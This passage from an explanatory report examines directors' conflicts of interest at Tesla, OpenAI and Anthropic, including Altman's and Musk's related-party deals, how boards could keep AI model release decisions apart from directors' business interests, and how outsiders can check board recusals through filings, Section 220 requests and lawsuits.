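Approval by the directors would have been a closer call. Four of the seven, Musk, Kimbal, Gracias and Buss, had strong ties to SolarCity, so the board would have needed a committee. Slights's committee of one would no longer be enough, so Denholm would have needed a second disinterested director. If Tesla's board had found that Jurvetson met Nasdaq's test, the law would have presumed he was disinterested. At the closing price, his own SolarCity shares were worth about $8.5 million and his firm's about $98 million. He testified that his personal holding was no more than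 an ordinary day's swing in his wealth. I doubt that this resolves the concern about his firm's stake, but a shareholder would have had to show that the stake impaired his judgment.

Slights left open whether Musk controlled Tesla. He took some comfort from law professor Ann Lipton's observation that doubt about who counts as a controller may make boards more careful. The 2025 amendment removes much of that doubt, so boards now know the minimum they must do.

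### Sam Altman's holdings

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer presented a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman held shares. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) gives the value of his stakes at the end of 2025: $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is developing nuclear fusion; $633 million in Stripe, a payments company; and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

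Altman holds no shares in OpenAI directly. This makes the conflict worse in a deal with one of his own companies, although people often treat it as a safeguard because he doesn't profit when OpenAI does. If OpenAI overpaid Helion, Altman would have no direct shareholding in OpenAI to lose value, whereas Musk bore about 22 percent of any overpayment for SolarCity through his Tesla shares.

| Company | Altman's interest | Dealings with OpenAI | What is known about approval |
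|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Shares once worth over $600 million; sold by the end of 2025 | Licence to use Reddit's posts, May 2024 | OpenAI said its chief operating officer led the deal and its independent directors approved it |
| Helion | $1.7 billion at the end of 2025; chairman until recently | Non-binding agreement to buy power, 2024 | Altman says he stays out of discussions where he could have a conflict |
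| Oklo | Investor; chairman until April 2025 | No supply deal when he stepped down | Oklo said his departure would make it easier to work with AI companies |
| Cerebras | Early investor | $10 billion contract for computing capacity | The same general statement as for Helion |

The Reddit deal is the best documented of the four. When OpenAI announced the licence, it disclosed Altman's shareholding and said who had negotiated and approved the deal. The Law Reporters' *Altman Holds Stakes Worth Over $2B in Companies Linked to OpenAI* gives the value of his shares. But the chief operating officer, who negotiated the deal, reports to Altman and may not want to disappoint him. A director such as Denholm would have been a better negotiator.

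Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stepped down as chair of Oklo, which designs small nuclear fission reactors. The timing was sensible because he left the role before Oklo had any supply deal with OpenAI. He did not need to represent both companies in a negotiation, and Oklo could look for other customers without him seeing its plans. He still had an interest in Oklo as a shareholder.

### Helion and Cerebras

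Altman first invested in Helion in 2015 and led a $500 million funding round in 2021. Fortune's *How much is OpenAI billionaire Sam Altman worth* (2024) reports that he told an interviewer he had put "all my liquid net worth" into Helion and Retro. GeekWire reported his testimony that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing capacity, and that he did so while chairing the board of Helion, which hopes to sell energy.

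Musk's lawyers argued that Altman had used his position at OpenAI to raise the value of his investments. Altman replied that he had stayed out of discussions where a conflict could arise and called this routine corporate governance, according to Outlook Business.

Altman can easily stay out of discussions about Helion's own contract, but his shares also give him an interest in energy deals that don't involve the company. If OpenAI signs a long contract for gas or fission power, for example, it needs less from Helion. Recusing himself from all such deals would mean giving up a large part of his job as chief executive. The 2024 agreement doesn't commit OpenAI to buy anything, which limits the direct harm. But Helion has yet to sell power, and it can use even a non-binding agreement with OpenAI to attract investors.

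The most serious allegation appears in Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷*, a hostile Chinese article based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal and The Information. It says Altman once asked OpenAI to invest $500 million in Helion and gave up after people inside the company objected. If so, colleagues stopped a bad deal, as Tesla's directors did with SolarCity's loan. But Altman would have been proposing deals as well as staying out of them. Section 144 allows an interested director to propose a deal, provided the people who approve it know he proposed it.

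The same article reports that Thrive Capital, a large OpenAI investor, invested in Helion in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion. At that valuation, Altman's stake of about 26 percent was worth at least $4.1 billion. If a power contract with OpenAI raised Helion's value by 5 percent, he would gain about $205 million, which is a material amount.

Fairness would also be hard to prove. Tesla's bank could compare SolarCity with other publicly traded solar companies, but no fusion plant sells electricity, so there is no market price to check. GeekWire says Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Helion's first commercial plant from 2028, and that agreement may be the best comparison. Microsoft is a major OpenAI shareholder, but it has its own money at risk and can judge the technology. OpenAI could ask Helion for terms at least as good as Microsoft's.

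OpenAI's January 2026 contract with the AI chipmaker Cerebras is much larger, at $10 billion according to the newsletter Analytics Drift. Wallstreetcn reports that Altman's shares rose more than sixfold in value in the following months, as Cerebras prepared to go public. Demand for AI chips was already rising, so the contract can't explain the whole increase, but a chip company looks much safer to investors with OpenAI as a customer. Computing capacity at least has many sellers, so OpenAI could show that the deal was fair by publishing how Cerebras's price and speed compared with its rivals'.

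OpenAI doesn't appear to have said which directors approved either agreement. If Altman was the only director with a stake, the board could easily have protected the Cerebras contract by having its disinterested members approve it after he disclosed his shares and any part he played in the talks. Outsiders would know whether it did if OpenAI published a sentence like the one about Reddit.

OpenAI's confidential prospectus will bring more scrutiny of these deals, as *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) predicted in June. Wallstreetcn reports a figure from the prospectus, that 45 percent of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties, and presents it as evidence against Altman. But the figure includes the large sums OpenAI pays Microsoft, which is a related party because of its own shareholding, for computing, so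 it doesn't show how much went to companies in which Altman has invested.

### Greg Brockman

Brockman, OpenAI's president, has not been a director since November 2023, but Section 144 covers officers too. Analytics Drift reports that a congressional committee looking into Altman's dealings cited Brockman's stakes in companies that Altman's family fund had backed. If OpenAI made a deal with one of those companies, its two most senior executives could both gain.

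That makes Brockman a poor substitute for Altman when Altman recuses himself. Brockman may have a similar conflict with Stripe, where he was chief technology officer before he helped found OpenAI. The board should know whether he still owns Stripe shares before he leads a negotiation with the company.

Brockman also holds equity in OpenAI, so unlike Altman, he has something to lose if it overpays. But that equity gave him a personal interest in whether the nonprofit created a profitable company and on what terms. Musk's lawyers used a 2017 diary entry in which Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. The entry shows that he thought about money, as most founders do, but not that he put it ahead of the charity's mission.

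In Brockman's view, D'Angelo should have left the board or partly recused himself over Quora's chatbot. That is a useful standard, and by it Brockman and Altman should stay out of any choice between suppliers when they own shares in one of them, including the early stages, when staff decide which companies to consider.

### Dealings among Musk's companies

Musk has continued to make deals among his companies since SolarCity. He founded the AI developer xAI in 2023 while running Tesla, which also presents itself as an AI company. In June 2024, Tesla shareholders sued, accusing him of diverting talent and opportunities to xAI. That month, reporters found that he had told Nvidia to send chips reserved for Tesla to X and xAI instead. Musk replied that the chips would have sat in a warehouse because Tesla had nowhere to install them.

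The deals have since grown much larger:

| Date | Deal | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | xAI buys large batteries from Tesla | About $200 million, then about $430 million |
| March 2025 | xAI buys the social network X for shares | X valued at $33 billion after debt, xAI at $80 billion |
| July 2025 | SpaceX reportedly agrees to invest in xAI | $2 billion |
| January 2026 | Tesla agrees to invest in xAI | About $2 billion |
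| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI for shares | xAI valued at $250 billion, SpaceX at $1 trillion |

The battery sales are the easiest to defend, because Tesla sells the same product to many other customers and can compare prices. A start-up's shares are harder to value, and Musk's unequal stakes in the two companies matter more when Tesla buys them. Suppose he owns 15 percent of Tesla and 45 percent of xAI. If Tesla overpays by $100 million for new xAI shares, he loses about $15 million through Tesla and gains about $45 million through xAI.

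Tesla answered that it invested on the same market terms as the other investors in that funding round. This is good evidence of a fair price if those investors were free to refuse. Some were large institutions with no obvious reason to do Musk a favour. But one was Valor Equity Partners, the firm of Antonio Gracias, who had recused himself alongside Musk in 2016.

Tesla's shareholders had held a non-binding vote on investing in xAI two months earlier, in November 2025, but the result was ambiguous. About 1.06 billion votes were in favour and 916 million against, with 473 million abstentions. The proposal won almost 54 percent of the votes for and against, but less than half if abstentions are counted. Musk owned more than 400 million shares. If he voted them in favour, the other shareholders cast more votes against the investment than for it, and the proposal would have failed in a vote of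 disinterested shareholders.

Delaware's Section 144 would not have required such a vote, because Tesla and SpaceX have both reincorporated in Texas, which also lets companies limit shareholder lawsuits. They could still follow Delaware's steps voluntarily. In the sale of xAI to SpaceX, each company would then have had a committee with its own bankers and the power to reject the deal.

Finding people for those committees could be difficult. In 2016 Jurvetson was a director of Tesla and SpaceX and owned shares in Tesla, SpaceX and SolarCity. Many of Musk's investors still back several of his companies, so committee members should have to list their holdings in all of his companies before they start.

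## Keeping safety decisions separate from directors' business interests

The rules on directors' deals are designed for boards that are considering a contract. When an AI developer's board decides whether a model is safe to release, it may have no contract to approve, but the decision can still be worth millions to several directors' companies.

### A request for 90 more days

Suppose a developer with nine directors plans to release a model on 1 March. In February, its safety team finds that the model will help users break into computer networks if they ask in the right way, and asks for 90 more days to fix the problem and retest. Three directors run companies that are waiting for the model, and two others also stand to gain or lose.

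| Director | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|
| Bank's chief executive | A customer assistant that would save $40 million a year starts three months late, which costs the bank about $10 million of its $4 billion yearly profit |
| Drug maker's chief executive | A ten-year research project starts three months late |
| Legal software start-up's chief executive | The company has four months' cash and nothing to sell without the model |
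| Developer's own chief executive | The developer misses the revenue target that decides the chief executive's bonus |
| Retired investor | A rival developer, in which the investor owns $20 million of shares, wins some of the impatient customers |

The start-up's chief executive has the most obvious conflict, because the delay could destroy the start-up. The retired investor's conflict is easier to miss because it favours caution. That director should also leave the meeting, even if the delay is right, because the others can't tell whether the director supports it because of the test results or the shares. The developer's chief executive should explain the plan, answer questions and then leave.

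Delaware courts generally ask whether a director stands to gain or lose in a way that the company's shareholders don't, regardless of how many other customers are affected. The heads of the bank and the drug maker could object that thousands of companies are waiting for the same model, but that doesn't reduce the bank's $10 million loss.

California's ethics law for public officials makes more allowance for this objection. It generally lets officials take part in decisions that affect their finances no differently from the public's, so a council member who owns a house can usually vote on a city-wide property tax. A board could adapt the idea by comparing a decision's effect on each director's company with its effect on a typical customer. The start-up could lose everything, whereas the bank would lose a quarter of 1 percent of its yearly profit, which is probably typical.

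The council member pays the tax too, though, whereas if the model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the people harmed are the patients, and they and the hospital might not be the developer's customers. Three directors who share a reason to want an early release are also more likely to carry the vote than one would be. For safety decisions, it is better to ask all three beforehand how a delay would hurt customers, and then keep them from voting.

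That leaves four directors to decide. One of the others can stay to make up a quorum, as in a vote on a contract, but the board may still be unable to reach a decision.

### Why rules for contracts fit a release badly

Unlike a contract, which needs the board's agreement to go ahead, a model release may go ahead as planned if the board can't agree to delay it. Suppose all nine directors attend a meeting, and a motion needs the votes of a majority of those present, which is five. The five directors with a stake abstain, and the other four all support the safety team. A motion to delay the release by 90 days gets four votes and fails, so the model is released on 1 March. A motion to release the model on 1 March gets no votes and also fails, so the model is not released. The four directors hold the same opinion in both cases, so whoever writes the motion can determine the result. A developer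 can prevent this with a standing rule that no model is released until directors without a stake have approved it.

The other steps in a normal conflict procedure don't help much either. The board can't look for a better offer, and a court can't compare the price with the market, because a delay has no price. Read literally, the IRS procedure wouldn't even require the three customer directors to leave the room, since the board isn't considering a transaction with their companies.

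Asking a director to leave can also reveal the information the board is withholding. This risk is smaller when the board is discussing a contract with the director's company, because the director already knows about the negotiation. But if the secretary tells the bank's chief executive that they can't see a paper on the March release, the chief executive can guess that the date may slip. The bank could then postpone its advertising or book capacity with another developer before any other customer hears of a problem. The secretary can avoid this by withholding safety papers from customer directors for every release, including those that go smoothly.

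By February, the board has already made many of the important decisions, including the testing budget, the number of safety staff and the revenue forecast. A director who wanted an early release could have argued for less testing months before. Money strongly influences these decisions. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that the finance chief should model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, including the computing bills, promises to customers and executives' pay. If the developer in the example expects $1 billion a month from the model, the delay could postpone or lose up to $3 billion of revenue. Directors who have seen that figure in November, and know the company can survive it, will find it easier to listen to the safety team in February.

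### The conditions on OpenAI's boards

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to build some separation into their structures. OpenAI gives a committee of the nonprofit Foundation the power to stop a release. Anthropic lets trustees who own no shares in the company choose most of its directors.

OpenAI's weak point is that its two boards are nearly identical. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that grades the company's first year under its new structure. Those nine would have much the same trouble with a 90-day delay as the board in the example. Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers, Taylor runs a customer that also competes with OpenAI, D'Angelo's Quora may still be a customer, and Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. That leaves Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone, Ogunlesi and Seligman, but Ogunlesi's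 investment firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, invests in data centres.

OpenAI's safety committee exists partly to keep safety decisions away from the company's board, and California and Delaware have made the committee hard to abolish. In October 2025 the two states' attorneys general agreed not to object to OpenAI's reorganisation if the company met certain conditions. Under the memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

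This goes well beyond the balancing that a PBC's directors usually do. Directors bound by the rule could not lawfully vote against the 90 days to save the company $3 billion, or to save a director's bank $10 million. But nobody can see a director's motives, and one who wants an early release for business reasons can always argue that humanity would benefit sooner.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand fixes or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If OpenAI's safety team wanted 90 more days, the SSC could impose the delay without a vote of the company's board. The SSC's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all its board and committee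 meetings and receives the same papers as its directors.

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise opposition to the reorganisation, called the mission-only rule and the committee's powers "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes conditions much like California's, but the two states worded one differently. Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, who don't serve on the company's board. California asked for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair, where NFP means the nonprofit. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board.

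OpenAI instead appointed someone new, Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the year was up. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had also joined the company's board, which would have left the condition unmet, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as an observer at the company. The campaign accepts on its page that his appointment satisfied the memorandum, but complains that OpenAI did the bare minimum. The complaint seems fair, since two directors out of 11 can't win a vote.

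### Serving on both boards

Someone who sits on two boards owes full loyalty to both, the Delaware Supreme Court said in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), a case about directors who served both a parent company and its subsidiary. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Hedley and three other critics, argues that even well-informed directors acting in good faith would find it hard to keep the two roles apart. If those directors end up loyal mainly to the company, the critics say, the OpenAI Foundation's power to hire and dismiss the company's directors is almost meaningless.

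Recusal can't solve this. Vince can leave the room when the board discusses his bank because the bank is a small part of OpenAI's business. But overseeing the company is a large part of the Foundation board's work, so a dual director who left whenever the company came up would miss much of what the Foundation needs directors for. If all nine dual directors left, only Kolter and Christiano would remain. If the Foundation had to decide whether to replace a company director who kept pressing for early releases, nine of the 11 people deciding would be either that director or the director's colleagues on the company board.

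Defenders of the overlap can argue that shared directors are how the nonprofit controls the company in practice. A separate Foundation board would know mostly what the company's executives chose to report. Dual directors read the company's own papers, question its managers and can act on the mission immediately. Parent companies often put their own people on a subsidiary's board for the same reasons. The memorandum partly supports this argument, since only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself.

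After the reorganisation, the Foundation held only about 26 percent of OpenAI Group PBC, and outside shareholders and employees held most of the rest. According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation opposed a removal and still held 26 percent, about 90 percent of the other shares would have to vote for it. Even so, this power gives the nine directors a reason to keep investors content.

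The SSC chair's position is a better reason to doubt the defence. Kolter gets the company's papers and attends its meetings without being a director, so the Foundation can be well informed without so many dual directors. OpenAI could keep three or four for continuity and give the others Kolter's arrangement.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen went further and called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The dismissal of Altman in 2023 is evidence against that claim, because the nonprofit's directors overruled the company's management and went against its investors' wishes. But Altman was reinstated within days, so Weissman could fairly cite the same episode to support his claim.

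Two of California's terms deal directly with dual loyalty, and both rely heavily on the company to carry them out. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on what they owe each one, given by outside lawyers and the company's compliance chief. It would be better if the Foundation chose the trainer. The company's board must also have a majority of independent directors, who have no relationship or interest "that could compromise their judgment". Read literally, that test is stricter than Nasdaq's, and the chief executive of a large customer would be unlikely to pass it, but the company's board decides who does. The critics worried in 2025 that OpenAI was already calling directors independent despite their ties to it through other organisations, and it has since added two bankers whose companies are customers.

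### The outside ties of safety committee members

The SSC is a better place for the decision than the company's board only if its members have fewer conflicts. When OpenAI put it under independent directors in September 2024, the members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If D'Angelo still serves on it, he has a vote on when OpenAI releases new models while heading a company that sells access to them. Poe's users want a new model on the day it appears, so he is in much the same position as the customers in the example. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that he owns shares in Cerebras, which gains when OpenAI needs more computing capacity. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether he recuses himself from any of the committee's decisions.

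Kolter's business tie, by contrast, gives him a slight reason to ask for extra safety tests, as the retired investor had. He heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and co-founded Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses and sells protection against such attacks. Gray Swan earns more when developers do more safety testing. That bias is less worrying in a safety committee than a wish for speed, but it becomes a problem when Gray Swan supplies the evidence. In January 2025, when Kolter was already chairing the committee, OpenAI used Gray Swan's platform to test how well its o3-mini model resisted attempts to get around its safeguards. A chair with a stake in the testing firm may find it hard to question its results, and OpenAI's staff may find it hard to drop the firm.

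Gray Swan also works for OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic has published results from a Gray Swan test of one of its Claude models, so Kolter's company may know a rival's weaknesses while he reads OpenAI's plans.

OpenAI disclosed more about Kolter than about its customer directors, since it named Gray Swan when it announced his appointment. It doesn't seem to have published what it pays the company or which decisions Kolter stays out of. He shouldn't have to miss release decisions altogether, because the committee would lose its chair and one of its few members who can judge the technical evidence. It would be enough for him to take no part in choosing or paying testing firms, and for the committee to get a second firm's results whenever a decision would depend on Gray Swan's. People who know how to attack these models tend to work for companies that are paid to do it, so any developer that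 wants expertise on such a committee will face this problem.

Christiano's case is the best documented because the Foundation has said what he will stay out of as a government adviser. He is barred from all model evaluations, not only those of OpenAI's models. This matters because a harsh government report on an Anthropic model could help OpenAI as much as a lenient report on one of OpenAI's own. The bar also means the government loses his help with evaluations, the work he is best known for there.

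The Foundation's promise covers only Christiano's work for the government. It hasn't said what he will do at OpenAI if the government asks the company to delay a release, which would leave him voting on a request from his other employer. He may also know things about rivals' models from past evaluations. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so his register entry should show whether he kept any financial interest in the company. His appointment notice doesn't mention one. If the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit he founded, ever applies to the Foundation for money, he should stay out of that decision.

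Christiano's opinions about AI risk should be treated differently from business interests. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. An executive who wants to release a model might call him biased. But Christiano doesn't profit if he turns out to be right, and a board can reasonably want someone on its safety committee who takes the danger seriously. Disqualifying people for holding strong views about safety would tend to leave the committee to people who have thought little about it.

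Even members without outside ties act for a charity that gains financially when the company does. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. It also has a warrant for an undisclosed number of extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires growth of about 17 percent a year. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant will bias the committee towards speed. A single 90-day delay would hardly affect the chance of reaching the tenfold target, but routinely slower releases might. The committee can't recuse itself from the charity it belongs to, so the mission-only rule is the only protection against this conflict.

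The committee's members are also part-time. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in 2025 to give them full-time staff and outside experts, because a few directors can't follow a company with thousands of employees alone. Without that help, they depend on safety staff whose budgets and jobs the company's executives control. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams OpenAI has dissolved in about two years. Staff who have watched that happen may hesitate to ask for 90 more days.

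### Anthropic's financially disinterested trustees

Anthropic's safeguards start with the people who choose its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which brings no dividends or profits but lets the trustees elect and remove most of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how the trust's share of the seats grew in stages, so that it had little power while the company was young.

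Anthropic designed the trust with five seats, and Kahn lists four trustees in October: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them would lose money on Anthropic shares if the company held back a model for 90 days. OpenAI's dual directors are less clearly removed from the company's finances, because their board duties include looking after its shareholders.

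Trustees can have something to gain from the company even if they own no shares. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with management, and senior jobs at AI developers usually come with valuable shares. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. Anthropic could address this conflict by promising not to hire trustees for two years after they leave.

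Donations could create a similar tie. In October Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which will give money to philanthropic organisations. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the share sale, the fund would be worth $75 billion. Shah and Fontaine both run nonprofits that need donors. The fund is separate from the trust, and there is no sign that either nonprofit will receive anything from it. But a large grant could matter more to a trustee than a few shares would. The company should either rule out grants to organisations that trustees run or make any such grants public.

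### What the trustees can't control

The trust doesn't approve ordinary releases. Its role in releases looks narrow, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described it as able to block important decisions. Sharma explains that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. The risk report needs approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create most of the danger.

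At Anthropic, the request for 90 days would go first to the chief executive, one of the five people who left the room in the example. If he refused, the trustees could object, and they could replace the directors they had chosen. That threat is real, but replacing a director can take months. The seat that Jay Kreps left in May was still empty in early October, according to loops. With a similar delay, a model due on 1 March would have been out for months before a new director arrived.

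The trust's hold on the board has other limits. One of its seats needs additional approvals, according to Sharma. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Founders and employees generally own shares, so they are among those who would lose most from a long delay. They also know the technology better than the trustees do, and many joined because they worry about its dangers, so they might use this power well. But the trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, can protect a safety decision only as long as the founders and employees don't overrule them.

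The directors the trust elects don't have to meet the trustees' standard. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, names two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. If Narasimhan's company, Novartis, were waiting for the delayed model, he would have to step aside, leaving Liddell as the only member to decide. Anthropic has also used its exemption as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating and governance committee, which at many companies oversees the rules on directors' conflicts. An executive shouldn't decide whether a director is too conflicted to vote on release plans at the executive's own company.

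Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than OpenAI's to weigh the $3 billion cost of a delay against the danger, because they have the ordinary PBC duty to balance interests. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly" (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). A 90-day delay in the company's first year on the stock market would be such a test.

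Anthropic could copy OpenAI's approval right and give it to a committee whose members have no commercial ties to the company. Until it does, the trustees can help by choosing directors who know how to test models and whose own companies aren't waiting to use the next one. They could start with Kreps's old seat if it is still empty.

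## Checking from outside whether a board follows its rules

The best evidence of whether a director left the room is in the board's minutes, which companies don't publish. An investor, journalist or official can't simply ask to see the board's papers, as a trustee or fellow director might. Whether and how an outsider can get the minutes depends on who they are.

### What public filings show

A listed developer's public filings show its directors' outside jobs and its larger deals with those directors' companies, but no SEC rule requires it to report how often directors recuse themselves. Its annual proxy statement must name any director who attended fewer than 75 percent of meetings, which doesn't reveal recusals because a director who leaves for one item still counts as attending.

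Two other rules give outsiders more direct evidence of whether a board follows its rules. A listed company must identify any reportable deal with a director in which it didn't follow its own review policy. It must also tell investors within four business days if a director resigns over a disagreement, known to its executives, about the company's operations or policies. Companies seldom report either, so any such report is worth investigating.

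Both rules now cover Anthropic. Until OpenAI publishes its prospectus, outsiders have only its charity's filings and whatever the company chooses to announce.

### Requests for records under Section 220

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives shareholders a right to inspect company records. According to Skadden, some shareholders were using it to request emails and texts, much as they would in a lawsuit. In March 2025, the act that strengthened the protection for directors' deals also narrowed this right. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) lists the nine kinds of record that courts can now normally order a company to produce. Three are useful for checking a recusal: minutes of board and committee meetings, the papers directors received for their decisions, and questionnaires about directors' independence. The list limits minutes of shareholder meetings to three years but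 sets no such limit for board minutes.

Suppose a shareholder in an AI developer suspects that a director who is also a bank's chief executive stayed in the room while the board discussed the bank's contract. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Robert F. Moran v. UNATION, Inc* (2025) sets out how the shareholder can seek the company's records. The shareholder must send a written demand under oath, in good faith, for a purpose related to their interest as a shareholder. The demand must describe the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to the purpose. If the company refuses, or doesn't answer within five business days, the shareholder can sue.

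Someone investigating wrongdoing also needs a credible basis for suspecting it. An unusual discount for the bank soon after its executive joined the board might be enough, but the executive's board seat alone wouldn't be.

If the shareholder wins, the minutes should show when the executive left and returned. The shareholder normally wouldn't get the secretary's emails or the software log of who opened each paper, because neither is among the nine kinds of record. A board that wants shareholders to be able to check its information barriers should therefore list the withheld papers in the minutes.

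A court can go beyond the list in two situations. First, if the company lacks a record the law expects it to have, such as minutes, the court can order the "functional equivalent", which might be an email recording what the directors decided. Second, the court can order other specific records if the shareholder shows a "compelling need" for them and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) notes that the law expects only public companies to have independence questionnaires, so if OpenAI has none, a shareholder couldn't use the first exception to get a substitute.

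Getting records is slow even when the company barely resists. Robert Moran, the former chief executive and largest outside shareholder of the events company Unation, sent his demand in May 2025. Unation refused and then failed to defend the lawsuit, but the court didn't grant him nearly all the records until late December. Shareholders of the software company Dayforce waited longer. In November 2025, one of them asked for records about the company's sale to the investment firm Thoma Bravo. Dayforce handed over 54 documents by the end of the year, according to the opinion reproduced on Law.co, and the shareholders sued for more. On 6 August 2026, a magistrate found a credible basis for investigating the board's deliberations, according to Mondaq's *Another Minute About Minutes*.

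Journalists can't use Section 220 just by buying a share, because getting a story isn't a purpose related to being a shareholder. But their reporting can help a shareholder who qualifies. In March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on a request to Paramount by Rhode Island's public pension fund. McCarter & English's *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands* explains that the ruling covers when press reports based on confidential sources can support a request, and when a court may consider evidence that appears after the request. In a later case, described by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a New York Times article contradicted a board's formal minutes, and a magistrate ruled that the shareholder was entitled to informal board materials as well.

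A company can impose reasonable limits on how the shareholder uses and distributes the records, according to Zeberkiewicz, who helped draft the amendments, and Mammarella (2025). If the shareholder later sues, the company can also require the complaint to incorporate all the records the company produced, which makes selective quotation harder.

Section 220 is of limited help with OpenAI. A shareholder in OpenAI Group PBC can ask for that company's board minutes. The Foundation has no shareholders, so a shareholder in the PBC cannot use Section 220 to get the nonprofit board's 2023 minutes, which should show when Adam D'Angelo stepped out.

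### Documents from lawsuits

The most detailed public evidence about OpenAI's directors comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit, including Ilya Sutskever's deposition and the list of Sam Altman's investments. Anyone can read the exhibits and transcripts on the court's docket. Each side usually gets many more documents from the other under a confidentiality order, and the public sees them only if someone uses them in court or a judge unseals them.

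This evidence is also selective, because Musk's lawyers had every reason to show the jury a conflict but not a recusal that worked. If the exhibits contain no record of a director leaving the room, that is very weak evidence that the director stayed.

The prospect of a lawsuit can also keep people from creating evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported that when OpenAI considered investing in the fusion company Helion, some employees avoided a Slack channel about the deal because they feared their words might end up in court. The House Oversight Committee (2026) repeated this account in a letter to Altman.

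### Official inquiries in 2025 and 2026

That letter, dated 8 May 2026, is the most direct official inquiry so far into the outside interests of an AI company's directors. James Comer, the committee's Republican chairman, wrote that the committee was investigating whether money from nonprofits had inflated the value of companies in which executives or directors held stakes. He asked OpenAI for a briefing on the audit committee that reportedly reviews directors' and officers' conflicts. He also asked it to provide, by 22 May, all documents about the audit committee and every conflict of interest policy since 2015. That would include the policy OpenAI strengthened in 2024 and has apparently never published.

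Neither OpenAI nor the House Oversight Committee appears to have released the documents or said whether the briefing took place. The committee's lists of letters show no follow-up to OpenAI between 8 June and 1 July or between 17 August and 10 September. The letter is only a request, but the committee can issue a subpoena. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the next committee would have to decide whether to continue.

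Four days after Comer's letter, ten state attorneys general wrote to the SEC about Altman's investments. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* says they asked for "especially stringent scrutiny" of any OpenAI filing and accused Altman of a history of self-dealing. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) says the attorneys general worried about state pension funds, which would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares once index funds included them.

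The SEC has announced no result. OpenAI submitted its draft prospectus confidentially in June (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*), so any questions the SEC staff have asked about Altman's holdings would still be private. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the attorneys general influenced those questions.

The Justice Department's investigation of Andreessen Horowitz's board seats was also undecided in August.

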